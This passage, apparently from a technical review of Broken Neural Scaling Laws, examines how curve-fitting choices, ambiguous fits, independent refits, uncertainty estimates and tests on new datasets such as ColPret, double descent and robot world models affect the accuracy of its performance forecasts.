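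The training loss ranked the runs equally well, but it gave a median warning of only 50 steps, when the jump had almost begun. The small, gradual gains in copying before the jump had almost no relation to its timing, with a correlation of −0.03. BNSL faces a similar difficulty, because a slight early improvement may not indicate when a large one will follow.

Howe's results concern the timing of a change within one training run, so they don't show that anyone can predict the model size at which an ability will appear. The internal signal can also give false alarms. In an artificial language where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, the component formed in all ten runs that Howe had prevented from learning induction. Requiring early signs of copying as well removed these false alarms. Howe could choose these signals because researchers already knew how induction works.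 They would not normally have such knowledge about a capability that no model has yet shown.

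## Fitting choices and tests by other researchers

Two researchers can fit BNSL to the same measurements and get different forecasts, because each has to decide how to search for the constants, how many breaks to allow and which measurements to leave out. Any later test of BNSL therefore tests the formula together with a fitting method, and a poor result can come from either.

### The authors' procedure

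Caballero and colleagues start with a grid search, trying many combinations of values for the constants and keeping the one whose curve best matches the data. A least-squares program then starts from that combination and adjusts all the constants together until it finds no further improvement.

The grid matters because the program only searches near its starting point, so it may never reach a better set of constants that lies far away. A finer grid lowers this risk but soon takes a lot of computation. With ten values per constant, a one-break BNSL has a million combinations to try and a two-break BNSL has a billion, so a search with more breaks usually needs a coarser grid.

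The program minimises the squared difference between log(y + 1) and log(ŷ + 1). Adding 1 keeps the calculation stable when y is close to zero, but it also reduces the weight of percentage errors at low values. A 10% miss counts about 48 times as much where the error rate is 0.5 as where it is 0.05, while it counts equally at every level under RMSLE, the benchmark's score. On a falling curve, the low values are at the largest scales, so the points nearest the forecast get the least weight. This makes little difference if the curve falls only slightly, but it could matter on a steep one.

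Broken Neural Scaling Laws chooses the number of breaks, n, with a test that sets aside the largest fitted points. These are the points most likely to lie beyond a recent break, so without them the test may favour a curve without that break. Setting aside only the final point reduces this problem, but noise in that one measurement can then determine n.

The last choice is whether to crop, meaning to drop the points before a sharp break. Suppose a researcher measures the curve from the first worked example at 10^4, 10^5, 10^6 and 10^7. Its slope is −0.1 up to 10^6 and −0.5 beyond it. The best straight line through all four points on a log-log plot predicts an error of 0.038 at 10^9, which is almost five times too high. A line through only the last two points predicts the correct value, 0.0079. However, cropping leaves only two points to determine the slope, so any noise in them would directly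 affect the forecast.

### Fits that match the data equally well

Better searching does not fully solve the problem, because very different curves can match the same data almost equally well. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) measured how far apart the forecasts of such curves can be. It studied sums of power laws with a floor; M2 is the version with one input. Its algorithm divides the possible values of the constants into boxes, calculates a lower limit on the fitting error in each, and discards the boxes where that limit is too high for a near-best fit. The remaining boxes give a range that is guaranteed to contain the forecasts of all the near-best fits.

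On a synthetic dataset, they found two curves whose fitting errors were both within 1% of the lowest possible. At 300 times the training range, the curves' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. A developer needs this estimate to decide how much computation to buy. The curves' predicted losses differ much less, because loss falls slowly with computation. On a pure power law with k = 0.1, using 74.6 times as much computation lowers the loss by only about 35%.

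Mlodozeniec and Frei also examined four published sets of measurements, including one from Meta's Llama 3 language models. For each set, they made a standard fit and then looked for other curves that matched the data at least as well. These curves gave forecasts of the computation needed that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of this spread came from an imperfect search for the best fit, since the errors of the standard fits were 2% to 180% above the minimum.

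Their method does not cover BNSL, so applying their result to BNSL is an inference. M2 is a BNSL with no breaks, so any M2 curve that fits the data to a given standard is also a BNSL curve that meets that standard. BNSL must therefore allow at least as wide a range of forecasts as M2 under the same standard. The size of any difference would depend on the data.

The starting point can change the result even for these simpler formulas. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) compared five ways of choosing it by fitting a two-input power law to three datasets. One was BNSL's method of starting only from the best point on the grid. On one dataset, BNSL's method gave a different fit from the other four, which gave very similar fits.

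On another dataset, BNSL's method gave the result closest to a well-known published law, and starting from all 4,500 grid points gave the result furthest from it. This does not make BNSL's method better, because the full search includes the one starting point that BNSL's method uses and so should fit the data at least as closely.

Choices like these are often hard to check. Of the 51 scaling-law papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, only 28 described their curve fitting and 19 came with analysis code. The BNSL paper is easier to check than most because it describes the fitting method, the quantity minimised and how the starting point was chosen. It also reports tests of the formula on held-out points.

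### Refitting BNSL on the original benchmark

Lee and colleagues tried to repeat the BNSL results for *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025). They obtained code from the BNSL researchers, but it did not specify how to choose the number of breaks, or whether and where to crop. They asked for clarification and received no reply, so they built four versions from the description in the BNSL paper. The table gives the average extrapolation error (RMSLE) of each version.

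| Points used to choose the number of breaks | Cropping | Images | Language | Double descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 10% | No | 0.0406 | 0.0223 | 0.0468 |
| Final point only | No | 0.0432 | 0.0186 | 0.0379 |
| Last 10% | Yes | 0.0576 | 0.0231 | 0.0477 |
| Final point only | Yes | 0.0571 | 0.0228 | 0.0987 |

Cropping made the image forecasts worse by a third or more. On double descent, the worst version had 2.6 times the error of the best, with the same formula and data. Lee and colleagues used the version in the top row for their main results because some language forecasts failed when they chose breaks by the final point. The two language averages for the final-point method leave out those failures.

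Neither paper compares the refitted errors with the original ones. The next table compares them, using averages calculated from the per-curve errors that Caballero and colleagues published in their revised results.

| Part of the benchmark | BNSL, original | BNSL, refitted | M4, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.0059 | 0.0121 | 0.0158 |
| Birds 200 | 0.0158 | 0.0242 | 0.0302 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0278 | 0.0351 | 0.0315 |
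| Caltech101 | 0.0769 | 0.0911 | 0.0886 |
| Translation | 0.0099 | 0.0184 | 0.0208 |
| Language modelling | 0.0007 | 0.0016 | 0.0009 |
| BIG-Bench | 0.0068 | 0.0164 | 0.0123 |

In the refit, BNSL's error rose in every row and at least doubled on ImageNet, language modelling and BIG-Bench. BNSL originally had the lowest average error of the five formulas in all seven parts of the benchmark. After the refit, it had the lowest only on ImageNet, Birds 200 and translation, and it had the highest on BIG-Bench. Across all 72 image curves, its average error was 24% lower than M4's in the original results and 2% lower in the refit.

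The averages for M3 and M4 agree between the two papers to within about 0.0001, so Lee and colleagues probably used the same curves, held-out points and score. The change almost certainly comes from how they fitted BNSL.

Lee and colleagues may have fitted BNSL less carefully than its developers did. They applied one automatic rule to every curve, and they had less reason to tune BNSL because it was a baseline for their own method. BNSL's developers knew the method well and may have searched more thoroughly. However, none of the four versions had an average image error below 0.0406, compared with 0.0316 in the original results. A forecaster working from the published description is in a position more like that of Lee and colleagues than that of BNSL's developers, and should probably expect errors closer to those Lee and colleagues found.

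### New curves

Lee and colleagues also tested the five formulas on data outside the original benchmark. They used 192 curves from ColPret, a large collection of results from language models. These curves track performance as a model is trained on more text. They took another 16 curves from published experiments on double descent.

| Formula | ColPret | Double descent |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.0732 | 0.1140 |
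| M2 | 0.0545 | 0.1140 |
| M3 | 0.0837 | 0.1333 |
| M4 | 0.0410 | 0.0910 |
| BNSL | 0.0998 | 0.0468 |

BNSL had the highest average error of the five on ColPret, more than twice M4's. A shortage of measurements is a less convincing explanation here than on Caltech101, because each ColPret curve has at least 10 points and some have hundreds. Because the error is an average, a few very bad forecasts could account for much of it.

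BNSL's error on double-descent curves was about half of M4's. This comparison is stronger evidence than the original paper's two double-descent plots because it covers more curves and includes the competing formulas.

### Uncertainty and rising curves

One of Lee and colleagues' two objections to BNSL itself is that a fit gives a single curve with no indication of how far the true values might lie from it. A developer deciding whether to pay for a large training run needs to know whether the forecast is accurate to 1% or could be off by 50%.

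This objection also applies to M1 to M4, and adding uncertainty estimates to BNSL can partly answer it. Lee and colleagues did this with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many sets of constants compatible with the data and uses the spread of their forecasts. On double descent, these forecasts were about as accurate as the single curve (0.0494 compared with 0.0468). On images, they were much worse (0.0645 compared with 0.0406), mainly because of Caltech101.

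The other objection is that BNSL extends a rising final segment indefinitely, even though the error in double descent eventually falls again. Sampling BNSL curves to account for uncertainty did not help, because the sampled curves kept rising too.

Lee and colleagues propose an alternative to BNSL, a transformer trained on 1.6 million artificial scaling curves. Some of these curves fall throughout, some contain up to three breaks, and some fall, rise and fall again. Given the start of a new curve, the network predicts a range of likely values for the rest. Its average error was lower than BNSL's on images (0.0280), ColPret (0.0271) and double descent (0.0335). On translation its error was higher, at 0.0248 compared with 0.0184 for BNSL. Lee and colleagues suspect that training on complicated shapes made it less accurate on such simple curves.

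If a curve was falling at the last known point, the researchers left unseen breaks out of the training because they thought that allowing for such breaks would make the forecasts less accurate and too uncertain. If a curve was rising, they trained the network to expect a later fall, as experience with real curves suggested.

The network therefore handles rising curves better than BNSL but does not solve the problem of unseen breaks. In one double-descent plot, the known points stop before the error begins to rise, and the network does not predict the rise. Its designers also chose to assume that error will fall again after rising, which would mislead a forecaster on a task where performance keeps getting worse.

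### Predicting task accuracy from loss

Researchers also use BNSL to convert one measure of performance into another. A language model's loss, which measures how well it predicts text, is usually easier to forecast than its accuracy on a particular test. A developer can forecast a large model's loss and then use a second curve to convert it into an expected accuracy.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, tested how well BNSL converts loss to error rate. For each task, they fitted a one-break BNSL to pairs of loss and error rate from many training runs, then used the curve to predict error rates for models not in the fit. They compared it with a logistic curve, an S-shaped formula that many researchers use for the same purpose. For both formulas, they used the new models' true losses rather than forecasts.

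BNSL had a lower error than the logistic curve on four of the ten listed tasks, including HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible ending to a passage) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), and a higher error on the other six. Averaged over the ten tasks, both were off by about 3.5 percentage points of accuracy, so BNSL's ability to represent a break made little overall difference.

For both formulas, the error was about four times higher on unfamiliar model families than on new training runs of familiar models. The unfamiliar families were Pythia, which differs in its training data and includes much larger models, and OLMo-Hybrid, which also has a different design. Two models with the same average loss can be good at predicting different words, so their accuracy on a given task may differ. A curve fitted to one family does not account for this difference.

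These results provide little evidence of how well BNSL extends a single curve, because Hu and colleagues fitted it to some models and applied it to others, without using any accuracy scores from the models being predicted. Their own method, a neural network, outperformed BNSL on nine of the ten tasks, but it used the accuracy scores from the first 20% of each training run.

### Robot world models

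*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to BNSL's original purpose. RoboJEPA is a family of networks, called world models, that predict a compressed numerical description of what a robot's cameras will show after the robot takes a series of actions. The researchers trained versions with 22 million to 8 billion parameters and recorded the lowest prediction error achieved at each level of training computation.

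The researchers fitted four formulas to results from models with up to 2 billion parameters and used each to predict the results at 4 and 8 billion. DROID contains recordings from a real robot, and RoboCasa is a simulation. The errors are in thousandths.

| Formula | DROID | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor (M2) | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Second-order power law | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| BNSL, one break | 1.0 | 1.8 |
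| UNSL, one break | 1.4 | 5.7 |

BNSL clearly succeeded on new data, with about half the error of the ordinary power law on both datasets. But the second-order power law, which has four constants to BNSL's six, did even better. Its formula is L = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C), where L is the prediction error, C is the training computation and E is the floor. On a log-log plot, the slope of L − E changes steadily with scale instead of mainly around a break. With the constants fitted to DROID, it goes from about −0.22 at 10^20 operations to about −0.43 at 10^22, which is so gradual that there is no distinct break for BNSL to fit.

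The second-order formula explains no more than BNSL does, and it can give implausible results outside the fitted range. With the same DROID constants, it implies that below about 10^18 operations, more computation increases the error. None of the models used that little computation, so this did not affect the test.

The differences between the formulas were also small in practice. The prediction errors being forecast were around 0.2, so a miss of one or two thousandths is about 1% or less. Zholus and colleagues chose the second-order law because it did best on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so they had no larger models left to check that choice. BNSL and the second-order law gave nearly the same estimate of the floor, about 0.2 on DROID and 0.17 on RoboCasa. The ordinary power law gave a RoboCasa floor of 0.075, which would leave far more room for improvement from more computation.
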